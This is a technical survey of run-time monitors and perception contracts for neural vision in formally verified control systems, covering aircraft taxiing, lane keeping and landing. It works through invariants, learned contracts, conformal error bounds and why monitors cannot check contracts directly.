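# Run-Time Monitors for Neural Perception in Formally Verified Control Systems

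## The camera-guided control loop and what its safety proof assumes

A run-time monitor for neural perception checks, while a machine operates, whether the neural network reading its camera images is still accurate enough for safe control. Such monitors are designed for vehicles and robots that steer by learned vision, such as cars that keep their lane, drones that land themselves and aircraft that taxi along a painted line. Engineers can often prove mathematically that the controller of such a machine is safe if the position estimates it receives are roughly right. No comparable proof exists for the network that supplies the estimates, because its errors depend on light, weather and scenery in ways that no equation describes. The monitor compensates for this missing proof by checking the network during operation. Its design draws on control theory, machine learning and formal verification,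 which is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification.

### The loop, step by step

An aircraft, for example, may have to follow the centreline of a taxiway. Its true state is its distance from the line and its angle to it. A camera on the wing takes an image, which depends on that state and on the light, the weather and the marks on the tarmac. A neural network estimates the state from the image, and the controller, often a short formula, turns the estimate into a steering command. The aircraft then moves to a new true state, where the camera takes the next image. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes this cycle as sensing, perceiving, choosing and executing.

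Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the same loop as one equation, which in slightly changed letters reads

next state = f(x, g(h(x, c)))

Here x is the true state and c is the outside conditions, such as fog or low sun. The function h represents the camera and the network together, g the controller, and f the plant, which is the physical system being controlled. The true state enters this equation twice because the aircraft's motion depends on its true state both directly and through the controller, which acts on the network's estimate of that state. The perception error is the network's estimate minus the true state.

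Many studies of this loop use TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to help aircraft taxi, as part of a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. TaxiNet uses a single image from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the line.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 4,000 flight-simulator runs of an early version of this loop, with varied times of day, clouds, rain and starting positions. The aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centreline and then had to stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Runway intersections caused errors in the network's estimates, as did the aircraft's own shadow on clear afternoons. The team then re-tested the failures they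 had found, giving the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every failure disappeared, which showed that the estimates were at fault in those runs and the controller was adequate. After retraining, the best version of the network left the runway in 0.6% of runs.

### What closed-loop verification computes

Closed-loop verification analyses the whole control cycle for all runs at once, whereas a simulation follows one run at a time. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states and computes a set that contains every state the system could occupy one step later. It then repeats the computation from that new set. If none of these reachable sets touches the unsafe region, no run can enter it within the time the analysis covers.

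Exact reachable sets are rarely computable, so the tools compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. If these larger sets stay clear of the unsafe region, the system is safe, but an overlap is inconclusive because it may contain only states the system cannot reach.

A safety proof can cover an unlimited run time by using an invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to show that every state in it leads to another state in the set after one step, because the same reasoning applies to each later step. If the set contains no unsafe state, a system that starts inside it stays safe indefinitely.

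A simplified aircraft makes this concrete. Let p be its offset from the centreline in metres, positive to the right. The network reports y = p + e, where e is the perception error. At each step the controller steers back by half the reported offset, while wind and uneven ground push the aircraft sideways by some disturbance w of at most 2 m in either direction. The next offset is therefore

p − 0.5y + w = 0.5p − 0.5e + w

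If e is never more than 1 m in either direction, an aircraft that starts within 5 m of the centreline is still within 5 m after one step. In the worst case, all three terms act in the same direction, so half of the 5 m offset contributes 2.5 m, half of the 1 m error contributes 0.5 m, and the disturbance adds 2 m, for a total of 5 m. The band of 5 m either side of the centreline is therefore an invariant. Computing reachable sets gives the same answer but takes longer. An aircraft that starts within 1 m of the line is within 3 m after one step, within 4 m after two and within 4.5 m after three, and the bound approaches 5 m but never exceeds it.

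This result has no slack. Suppose the aircraft is 5 m to the right and the network estimates 2 m, an error of −3 m. The controller steers back by only 1 m, a gust pushes the aircraft 2 m further right, and it ends up 6 m out. If the error can reach E metres, the narrowest band this controller can hold is E + 4 metres either side, so each extra metre of perception error requires another metre of taxiway on each side.

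### Why images block a direct proof

The arithmetic above assumes the 1 m bound on the error and does not model the camera. A direct proof would analyse the camera and the network along with everything else, instead of assuming the bound. Researchers have been trying to construct one for years.

Verification needs a mathematical description of every component in the loop, but no formula maps an aircraft's position to the picture its camera will take. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) called the lack of such a formula a central challenge in verifying vision-based landing.

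The size of an image also makes verification harder. Many tools divide the input space into small cells and check each one separately. For a taxiing controller that reads the state directly, the input is two numbers, and a 128 by 128 grid has 16,384 cells. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied a version whose input was a greyscale image shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Even splitting each pixel's range in half would produce 2^128 cells, more than 10^38. Nearly all of them would hold visual noise that no camera on a runway will ever record. To exclude those cells, someone would have to define every image that looks like a runway in terms of pixel values.

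Katz and colleagues got around this by replacing the camera with a second neural network, trained to generate a plausible runway image from a given position and heading. Two more inputs varied the images of the same position. They joined this generator to the control network to form a single network with four inputs, which existing tools could handle. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for every image the generator could produce.

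In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided all 10,000 cells of an emergency-braking benchmark, proving 6,536 safe and showing that the other 3,464 contained a failure. The best earlier verifier had left 38% of the benchmark undecided. The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours for a system with two state variables and greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. On a colour version, they decided a little over 80%.

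Researchers disagree about how much variation the artificial camera should have. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the extra inputs, arguing that inputs without physical meaning make the verifier consider far more images than a real camera produces. Their model generates exactly one image for each state. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the changes in the environment that make the problem hard, and they use extra inputs that represent physical quantities such as lighting. Their approach seems better for a taxiway, where the same position looks different at noon and at dusk. Both models only approximate the camera, however. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system, that they trained and tested it on simulated frames, and that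 no formal guarantee relates it to the real sensor. The direct proof therefore has its own assumption, that the real camera produces only images the generator could produce, which is hard to check.

### The guarantee as an if-then claim

The alternative is to leave the image out of the proof and make an assumption about the network's numerical estimate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) models the estimate as the true state plus an error within a stated bound, and allows the error to take its worst possible value at every moment. A perception contract refines this idea by stating which estimates are acceptable for each true state. The assumption is now expressed in metres and degrees, and the rest of the loop is ordinary control engineering.

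In Lin and colleagues' taxiing study, a slightly wider error bound was enough to make the safety proof fail. The aircraft starts on the centreline, the runway ends 10 m to either side, and the proof covers 20 seconds. They took their error bounds from the errors that a network made on a test set of simulated runway images. The proof succeeded with bounds wide enough to cover 99.68% of those errors, but with bounds that covered 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe in the worst case. One can always widen a bound until it contains every error, as they point out, but at some width the proof fails, and here it failed while a few errors per thousand were still outside the bound.

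For the simplified aircraft, the full claim has three premises. If

1. the plant model is right, so that the next offset really is p − 0.5y + w;
2. the disturbance bound holds, so that w never exceeds 2 m in size;
3. the error assumption holds, so that e never exceeds 1 m in size at any step;

then an aircraft that starts within 5 m of the centreline stays within 5 m of it for as long as it taxis.

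The calculation proves that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises are true. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) gives the general form of guarantees for computer-controlled machines: a property proved of a model, together with assumptions that tie the model to the world, yields a property of the real machine. Without the assumptions, the result applies only to the model. A broken premise removes the guarantee but need not cause an accident. An aircraft exactly on the centreline could suffer the 3 m error described earlier and end up no more than 3.5 m out.

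Probabilistic safety analyses also depend on assumptions. Scarbro and Mangal's safety guarantee holds if the network's true error rates lie within intervals estimated from data. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) computed the probability that TaxiNet would steer an aircraft off the taxiway, assuming that images in operation follow the same fixed distribution as the test images. They describe relaxing that assumption as important future work.

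The error assumption is the weakest of the three premises. Control engineers have long experience of modelling vehicles and bounding disturbances, but the vision networks in common use, as Miao and colleagues note, come with no error specification. On the 11,108 images that Păsăreanu and colleagues used, TaxiNet's estimate of the sideways offset was wrong by 1.185 m on average, so even the average error would exceed the 1 m bound for the simplified aircraft. (The real taxiway in that study allowed 8 m either side and the real controller was different, so the comparison conveys only the scale of the errors.) Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, and concluded that many safety proofs leave the quality of perception implicit. Assumptions about sensing and perception made up 8.5% of the labels they assigned, against 53.8%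 for assumptions about models.

A system can't check the error assumption directly during operation, because the error is y − p, and a system that knew p exactly would not need the network. A run-time monitor therefore relies on indirect evidence, such as whether the current image resembles the training images or whether another sensor agrees with the estimate, and raises an alarm when the assumption seems broken. The alarm hands control to a simpler fallback controller with its own safety proof, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which the system responded by slowing or halting the taxiing aircraft. A monitor can miss a violation, staying silent while the error assumption is broken, or raise a false alarm while the assumption holds.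 False alarms waste time and eventually wear out the crew's patience, and the Collins design explicitly aimed to minimise unnecessary stops on the runway. A missed violation leaves the network steering outside the conditions of the proof, without warning. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces a measure of monitor quality that counts only overconfidence as a fault, reasoning that false alarms are safe and missed alarms are not. This reasoning assumes that the fallback controller is safe from any state in which it has to take over.

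## Perception contracts: how much error the controller can tolerate

How much perception error a monitor should allow depends on the controller. The 1 m bound for the simplified aircraft is safe, but it rules out many harmless errors. A perception contract is more exact because it allows an estimate if the controller can act on it and still keep the system inside its invariant.

### Safe estimates in the taxiing example

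For the simplified aircraft, a little algebra yields the contract. The next offset is p − 0.5y + w. Since the disturbance w is at most 2 m either way, the aircraft is certain to stay within 5 m of the centreline if p − 0.5y lies between −3 and 3. Solving for y gives the safe estimates at offset p:

2p − 6 ≤ y ≤ 2p + 6

| True offset p | Safe estimates | Estimates the 1 m bound allows |
|---|---|---|
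| 0 m | −6 to 6 m | −1 to 1 m |
| 3 m | 0 to 12 m | 2 to 4 m |
| 5 m | 4 to 16 m | 4 to 6 m |

The safe range of errors is 12 m wide at every position, while the uniform bound allows a range of only 2 m. On the centreline, the aircraft has 5 m to spare on each side, so the network can be wrong by 6 m in either direction. At the right-hand edge of the band, the direction of the error matters more than its size. If the estimate is 2 m too low, the controller steers back too little and a gust can push the aircraft out of the band. An estimate that is 11 m too high is still safe, because the controller steers back 8 m, to 3 m left of the centreline, and even a 2 m gust to the left leaves the aircraft inside the band.

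A uniform error bound has to be small enough for the worst position and the worst direction, and it applies everywhere. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains the idea with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour: a driver who keeps the needle 5 below the limit never speeds. That driver gives up the same 5 miles per hour on every road. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) treats the uniform bound as a special case of a perception contract, one that works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary.

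The calculation for the aircraft uses the plant, the controller and the invariant, but not the network. A different controller would have a different contract. If the controller steered back by the whole reported offset instead of half of it, the safe estimates would be those within 3 m of the truth at every position. It would tolerate larger underestimates at the edge of the band but only smaller errors on the centreline.

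### Two definitions and a theorem

Researchers have published the idea in two forms. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a predicate, or condition, on the true values that the network should report and the estimate that it does report. The predicate is a contract if, whenever it is true of such a pair, the system remains in its invariant when the controller acts on that estimate. This must hold in every situation that shares those true values, for example at every vehicle speed that the model allows.

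The other form is a set-valued map, a function M that assigns to each true state x a whole set M(x) of estimates. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, state two conditions for it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use closely related conditions under the names that have since become usual:

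- Conformance: in every state and every environment under consideration, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if the estimate can be any member of M(x), the system still meets its safety requirement.

For a contract to be useful, M(x) must be wide enough to contain the network's estimates but narrow enough that the controller is safe with any estimate in it. Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, the network conforms automatically, but the controller is unlikely to be safe. If M(x) contains only the true value, safety follows from the proof for perfect perception, but no real network conforms.

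The two forms contain the same information, since the predicate is true of a pair exactly when the estimate belongs to M(x). But Li, Yang and colleagues call a map a contract only if it satisfies both conditions, whereas Astorga and colleagues include only correctness in the definition and make conformance a separate premise of their main theorem.

By that theorem, the real system is safe if four premises hold. The model of the environment must be able to reproduce every transition the real environment makes. With this model and perfect perception, the controller must have an invariant that contains no unsafe state. The contract must preserve the invariant. Finally, the real network's estimate must satisfy the contract in every state the system reaches.

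The proof shows by induction on the number of steps that each state the real system reaches has a counterpart in the model that has the same true values and lies in the invariant. This holds at the start. At each later step, the network's estimate satisfies the contract, so the resulting command keeps the model inside the invariant. The model can also reproduce whatever the real environment does next, so the new real state again has a counterpart in the invariant.

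Software can check the invariant and the contract, because both are mathematical objects. Every control proof assumes that the model is faithful. Nobody can prove conformance, because, as Astorga and colleagues explain, no formal specification links images to the true positions they show. Tools that verify neural networks cannot prove it, because they relate a network's output to its input image, whereas the contract relates the output to the true state. Astorga and colleagues instead recommend extensive testing, which can raise confidence in conformance but not prove it.

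### An invariant with room for error

The choice of invariant can make a contract impossible to satisfy. Engineers often prove stability by showing that a vehicle never moves further from its ideal path. If the taxiing aircraft had to meet this standard with no wind, any estimate from 0 to 20 m would be acceptable when the aircraft was 5 m to the right of the centreline. At 0.1 m, the estimate would have to be between 0 and 0.4 m, and on the centreline it would have to be exactly zero.

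Hsieh and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated electric car that keeps its lane by camera. Their invariant required that a combined measure of sideways offset and heading error never increase. In some parts of the state space, more than 90% of the network's test estimates fell inside the contract, but few or none did around the centre of the lane, where the car was safest. A tiny error there can make the car steer slightly away from the centre, which breaks the invariant even though the car is far from the lane boundary.

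Astorga and colleagues relaxed the invariant for the same car, allowing the combined measure to rise as long as it stays below a small threshold. The rule against increases therefore applies only when the car is some way off centre or badly aligned. They divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions. With the same network and images, relaxing the invariant raised the number of regions where all the training estimates were safe from 22 to 30.

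### Learning a contract from images

The range from 2p − 6 to 2p + 6 is the largest possible contract for the simplified aircraft, because with any estimate outside it, some gust could push the aircraft out of the band. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the equivalent for a finite-state model of a taxiing aircraft. They first check that the controller is safe with perfect perception. They then work backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead there, and exclude those sequences. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption about the perception network that guarantees safety.

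With continuous positions, trigonometric functions and a range of speeds, the largest contract can be too complicated to write down in a simple logic. Astorga and colleagues therefore learn a smaller contract from data. They run the network on images whose true positions they know and record each pair of true and estimated values. A solver labels a pair positive if the controller's response preserves the invariant, and negative otherwise. Their program then uses the labeled pairs to learn the contract iteratively.

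1. A decision-tree learner proposes a contract in the form of nested yes-or-no tests on sums and differences of the true and estimated values. The tree must classify every labelled pair correctly.
2. A verifier, the optimisation solver Gurobi, searches for a pair that the proposed contract accepts but that lets the system leave its invariant. Any such counterexample joins the data as a negative example, and the learner tries again. If the verifier finds none, the search is over.

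On the simplified aircraft, the learner might start with a contract that accepts any estimate within 3 m of the truth. The verifier would return a counterexample in which the true offset is 5 m, the estimate is 2 m, and a gust could carry the aircraft to 6 m. The learner might then split the cases, allowing an error of 3 m when the aircraft is within 3 m of the centreline and 1 m when it is further out. This contract passes. It is simple and permits more than the uniform bound, though less than the largest contract.

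The finished contract accepts every safe pair in the training data and preserves the invariant. However, Gurobi rounds numbers and approximates trigonometric functions, so it sometimes returns a counterexample that the contract already excludes. When Gurobi returns only such spurious counterexamples, Astorga and colleagues accept the contract but acknowledge that they have not strictly proved it.

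The learned contracts are short but hard to anticipate. One of them covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the lane centre and pointing back towards it. If the position error in metres and the heading error in radians add up to less than 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132. Otherwise, the heading error must be below 0.415, and a separate combination of true position, true heading and estimated heading must be at least 0.859. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such rules by looking at a network's errors.

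### Lane-keeping and crop-row experiments

The lane-keeping experiment used a simulation of the electric car, an existing lane-detection network called LaneNet and a standard steering controller. The training data were 24,144 pairs from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The car was up to 1.2 m from the centre of a 4 m lane and its heading was up to 15 degrees off. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s and the relaxed invariant, the program found a contract in all 40 regions when its tests could use both true and estimated values. The search averaged about five minutes per region where all the training estimates were safe, and nearly fifteen minutes elsewhere.

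The second experiment used a farm robot that drives between rows of maize 0.76 m apart, with a different network and different vehicle dynamics. The program again found a contract in each of the 25 regions, using 7,733 pairs.

Astorga and colleagues then tested the contracts on new images from simulated drives: 800 runs of 20 seconds for the car and 400 runs of 10 seconds for the robot. They measured how often a contract's classification of an estimate matched the solver's result on whether that estimate preserved the invariant. They call this precision, though it is closer to what statisticians call accuracy. The results below are for the relaxed invariant.

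| System | Values available to the contract | Precision where all training estimates were safe | Precision in the other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | errors only | 99.91% | 79.59% |
| Car | true and estimated values | 99.89% | 88.57% |
| Farm robot | errors only | 100% | 83.33% |
| Farm robot | true and estimated values | 100% | 99.49% |

In the difficult regions, contracts did better when they depended on the true state as well as the size of the error. This fits the taxiing example, where the same error is harmless at one offset and dangerous at another.

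High precision shows that the contract separates safe estimates from unsafe ones on new images, but not that the network conforms to the contract. A contract can score well by correctly rejecting a network's frequent mistakes. When the car was near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, its network often failed and the controller steered off the road. In ten of the 40 regions, some of the training estimates broke the relaxed invariant. The contracts there accept only the safe estimates, so they are correct, but the network is known to violate them.

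Hsieh and colleagues had earlier used a simpler shape, a disc, for the same car. In each region they fitted a linear formula to the network's estimates, centred a disc on the result, and enlarged the disc until it almost touched an unsafe estimate. When Astorga and colleagues compared the two methods, the disc method took about 5 seconds per region and the learned contracts took more than 90. On average, the discs covered 95% of the safe training pairs in the easy regions but only 51% in the difficult ones, and they covered none in the worst region. The learned contracts covered almost all the safe pairs in every region.

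The taxiing example suggests why a disc does badly. When the true offset is 5 m, every estimate from 4 m to 16 m is safe, but a range centred on the true value can extend only 1 m each way before it includes unsafe estimates.

### Finding the conditions in which the contract holds

The lane-keeping studies fixed the range of lighting and road types before looking for a contract. Li, Yang and colleagues search for both the conditions and the contract. Their algorithm starts with a wide range of environments and fits a contract large enough to contain a chosen share of the network's actual errors there. It then computes the states the system can reach if its estimates can be anything the contract allows.

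If the reachable states stay within the safety requirement, the algorithm stops. If they lie partly outside, it splits the set of starting states, discards some environments in which the network performs badly, and fits a new, narrower contract to what remains. If at some moment the reachable states lie entirely outside the requirement, the algorithm reports those starting states and environments as a counterexample. Li, Yang and colleagues prove that the algorithm terminates if the contract converges to the network's actual output as the range of environments shrinks, and if the system meets or violates its requirement by some margin.

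Their main case is an aircraft that lands using a camera. It begins 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m and descends at 3 degrees. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The simulated environment has two variables, the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

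After 12 rounds of refinement on 40,000 samples, the algorithm found a contract that met the requirement and an irregular set of lighting conditions in which the contract applied. The set excluded most of the very dim and very bright conditions. It also excluded a patch of conditions with nearly normal ambient light, because glare at certain sun angles kept the network from detecting the runway points. At the same sun angles in dimmer ambient light, the network worked reliably because the sun made up for the missing light. Separate limits for brightness and sun angle would have missed this interaction.

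Simulated landings supported the result. All 30 landings in the accepted conditions met the requirement, while eight of ten in the rejected conditions violated it. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulations of it failed. The team also applied the method to a racing drone that flies through gates in varying fog and light. All 20 flights in the accepted conditions met the requirement, while 19 of 20 flights outside those conditions violated it.

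Even in the accepted conditions, the landing contract contained only 92.4% of the sampled estimates, so about one in 13 fell outside it. During the 30 successful landings it contained 98.6% of estimates, which left 410 outside, or about 14 per landing. In one of these landings, the aircraft left the computed reachable set but still met the requirement. The proof does not explain these successes, because it covers only a system whose estimates always stay inside the contract. How far a sample of errors can support a claim about all future errors is a statistical question, and for Li, Yang and colleagues the answer depends on how closely operating conditions resemble those they sampled.

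In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extend the method from showing that a system stays within limits to showing that it settles on a course. They use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity computed from the state that must keep falling until the system reaches a target region. A Lyapunov perception contract keeps the conformance condition but replaces the correctness condition with the requirement that the function fall for every estimate the contract allows.

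Requiring the offset to shrink can limit the estimate more tightly than an invariant does. When the simplified aircraft is at an offset of 4.5 m, any estimate from 3 to 15 m keeps it inside the band, but only estimates from 4 to 14 m guarantee that the offset shrinks whatever the wind does.

In the landing study, the target region corresponds to a deviation of less than 3.6 m from the reference path. The algorithm divides the state space into small cells and computes an upper bound on the function's rate of change in each. If the bound is negative everywhere outside the target region, the contract is valid. Otherwise, the algorithm narrows the range of environments and fits the contract again. Its final output includes an operating design domain, the conditions in which the system can be expected to work.

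Li, Ji and colleagues ran it on simulated images with varying light and sun angle, and on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. In both cases, the conditions in which the contract guaranteed stability again formed irregular combinations. Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing guarantees of this kind for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aeroplane.

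### Why a contract cannot serve directly as a monitor

To enforce a contract at run time, a monitor would compare each estimate with the acceptable set and hand over control when the estimate fell outside it. It cannot do this directly because the acceptable set changes with the true state, which, as Mitra and colleagues point out, is unavailable during operation.

For the simplified aircraft, the acceptable estimates begin at 4 m at the right-hand edge of the band and end at −4 m at the left-hand edge, so no value of y is acceptable at every p in the band. An estimate of zero, for example, satisfies the contract only if the aircraft is within 3 m of the centreline. The estimate alone therefore cannot confirm that the network is complying. It can only reveal extreme failures, because an estimate of more than 16 m in either direction is unacceptable everywhere in the band.

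The check is easy where extra instruments measure the vehicle's true position, as on a test track. Astorga and colleagues report that it takes 0.003 seconds. It can also catch errors that a simple safety check would miss. In one of their examples, the network detects only two lanes on a three-lane road, so a car in the rightmost lane keeps drifting towards the middle one. At low speed the car stays within its invariant, so the safety check finds nothing wrong. The estimate still violates the contract, because the same error at a higher speed would break the invariant.

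Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a monitor that doesn't need the aircraft's true position. They rewrite their weakest assumption to depend only on the sequence of estimates, so the monitor accepts a sequence only if it is safe for every true state the aircraft could be in. This monitor is sound but stricter than one that has access to the true state, and disturbances can make it useless.

Suppose the simplified aircraft starts within 1 m of the centreline. The monitor can work out the steering commands from the estimates, but it cannot observe the gusts, so the uncertainty in the aircraft's position grows to 3 m either way after one step, 5 m after two and 7 m after three. A band of 5 m either side of the centreline cannot contain an uncertainty of 7 m, so by the third step the monitor has to reject every sequence of estimates, including those of a perfect network.

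Checking the operating design domain helps somewhat, because a light sensor and a clock can indicate brightness and the sun's angle without using the aircraft's position. This check can keep the aircraft out of conditions that the analysis rejected, but it cannot identify the individual breaches that occurred under accepted conditions in the landing study. It also covers only the variables its designers thought to include.

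A more direct response is to invert the contract, as Miao and colleagues and *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) do, so that it takes an estimate and returns the true states that could have produced it. For an estimate of zero, the simplified aircraft would be within 3 m of the centreline. This bound holds only if the network satisfies its contract, which is what the monitor has to check.

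## Estimating the error bound of a real network from data

A perception contract describes the errors a controller can tolerate. Designers find out which errors a real network makes by testing it before deployment on images for which they know the true position. Some compute a bound directly from the measured errors. Others build a model of the camera and analyse the network on every image the model can produce. Designers can also assume a bound, prove the system safe under it, and compare it with the measured errors. Each kind of bound can be false in operation for different reasons, which determine what a monitor has to detect.

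### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose the designers of the simplified aircraft taxi it 19 times, with instruments that record its true position, and note the largest perception error in each run. Sorted by size, the last four values are 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 m. The designers want a bound that the next run will respect with a probability of at least 90%. The rule is to take the value at position k in the sorted list, where

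k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here N is the number of recorded runs and α is the accepted probability of failure. With 19 runs and α = 0.1, k is 18 and the bound is 1.0 m.

If the twentieth run takes place in the same conditions as the first 19, its largest error is equally likely to occupy any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 18th value only if it occupies one of the top two places, which happens with probability 2 in 20. This argument assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that the recorded runs and the new one would be equally probable in any other order. It doesn't require a model of the camera or knowledge of how the errors are distributed.

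Higher confidence requires a wider bound or more data. For 95%, k is 19 and the bound is 1.4 m. With that bound, the narrowest band this controller can hold grows from 5 m to 5.4 m either side of the centreline. For 99%, k is 20, but the list has only 19 values, so the rule gives no finite bound until the designers have recorded at least 99 runs.

The stated probability is also an average over all the samples that could have been drawn. Nineteen unusually easy runs would give a bound that later runs exceed more than one time in ten. A guarantee for the particular sample collected is possible, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) obtains it only under the stronger assumption that the errors are independent and identically distributed.

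### From single images to whole runs

A safety proof needs the bound to hold at every step, so the example uses the largest error in each run. A bound that holds for any single image with 95% probability is a much weaker guarantee. If the errors were independent, it would hold for all 90 images in a 90-step run only about 1% of the time. Errors in neighbouring images are usually related, because the same glare affects them all, but how they are related can't be inferred from a per-image guarantee.

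The common fix is to use the union bound, under which the probability of a failure at one or more steps is at most the sum of the failure probabilities for the separate steps. To keep that sum at 5% over 90 steps, the designers can allow each step a failure probability of only 1 in 1,800. The conformal rule then needs at least 1,799 runs to give a finite bound, and with exactly that many, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded there. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, consider such bounds too conservative for practical use over long runs. Reachability analysis adds to the conservatism, because the wider error bounds enlarge the reachable set at every step.

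Their alternative divides the state space into regions, because perception error often depends more on the system's state than on how long it has been running. Camera images blur at high speed, for example, and laser beams from a range sensor reflect badly at certain angles. Geng, Waite and colleagues record the largest error in each region during each run, and apply the conformal rule to each region separately. The union bound then covers a handful of regions instead of dozens of time steps, and the regions' failure probabilities add up to the overall α.

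A search algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions. It is set up to give tighter bounds in the regions that the system visits often and early in the run, because early imprecision grows with every later step. A reachability tool then computes the sets of states that the system can reach if the error takes any value up to the local bound. The real system can leave these sets only if some earlier error exceeded its local bound, which happens in at most a fraction α of runs, so the whole run stays inside the sets with probability at least 1 − α.

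They tested the method on two simulated systems, with 4,000 runs of each and a target of 95%. In Mountain Car, a standard benchmark, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and here a network estimates its position from an image. The other system is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser range sensor. The baseline was the best earlier method, which varies the bound over time instead of across regions.

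| System | Method | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | by region (7 regions) | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | by time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | by region (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | by time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the sets shrank by 21%, but verification took five times as long, because a reachable set that straddles a boundary between regions splits into branches that the tool has to follow separately. With only two regions, the sets were more than 70% larger than the baseline's. For the racing car, the total size fell by only 0.5%, but the proven distance from the walls rose from about 20 cm to 21 cm, and a larger share of test runs respected the bounds.

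### When a conformal bound fails

Even if conditions never change, a 95% bound allows the error to exceed it in one run out of twenty. The safety proof does not cover those runs, so a monitor would ideally catch large errors even in ordinary conditions.

The guarantee no longer applies if conditions change after calibration. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which deals with robots that plan around other moving agents, lists traffic density and road visibility among the changes that can invalidate a bound. The Mountain Car experiment did not test such a change. Its images had a blur that was absent from the network's training, but the blur was the same in the calibration and test runs. The experiment therefore shows that conformal prediction can give a correct bound for a network working under poor conditions, as long as the designers have sampled those conditions.

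A small change in the data distribution can reduce coverage only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a different application, that coverage falls by at most ρ if the old and new distributions differ by at most ρ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The same reasoning applies to perception. If the designers calibrated in dry weather and one run in ten now takes place in rain, a 95% bound still holds in at least 85% of runs. But that figure is an average over all weather. For the rainy runs alone, ρ could be as high as 1, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

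Changing the controller can also invalidate the bound. Geng, Waite and colleagues collect every calibration run with the controller they later verify, because the controller determines which states the system visits and therefore which images the network receives. If designers use a new error bound to retune the controller, the aircraft may spend more time in places where the network does badly. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses the same circularity in groups of robots, where wider safety margins change the robots' behaviour, which may change the errors the margins were meant to cover.

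As a precaution, designers can mark out the region that the calibration data cover. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) compresses each image into a short list of numbers, fits an ellipsoid around the lists from the calibration images, and uses the conformal rule to make it large enough to contain most of them. The ellipsoid helps keep the system away from unfamiliar inputs, but the guarantee still assumes that errors in operation are exchangeable with those in calibration.

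### Bounds from a model of the camera

A camera model lets designers check far more images than they could collect. For each small range of states, a verifier computes the most extreme outputs the network can give on any image the model can produce. In Katz and colleagues' taxiing study, where a generator network replaced the camera, these outputs were the smallest and largest steering commands.

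That generator was trained on 10,000 simulator images from a single 200 m stretch of runway. The team proved that, whatever images the generator produces, an aircraft that starts on the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, is near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. They could not determine whether an aircraft that starts close to the edge and points outwards leaves the runway before it returns.

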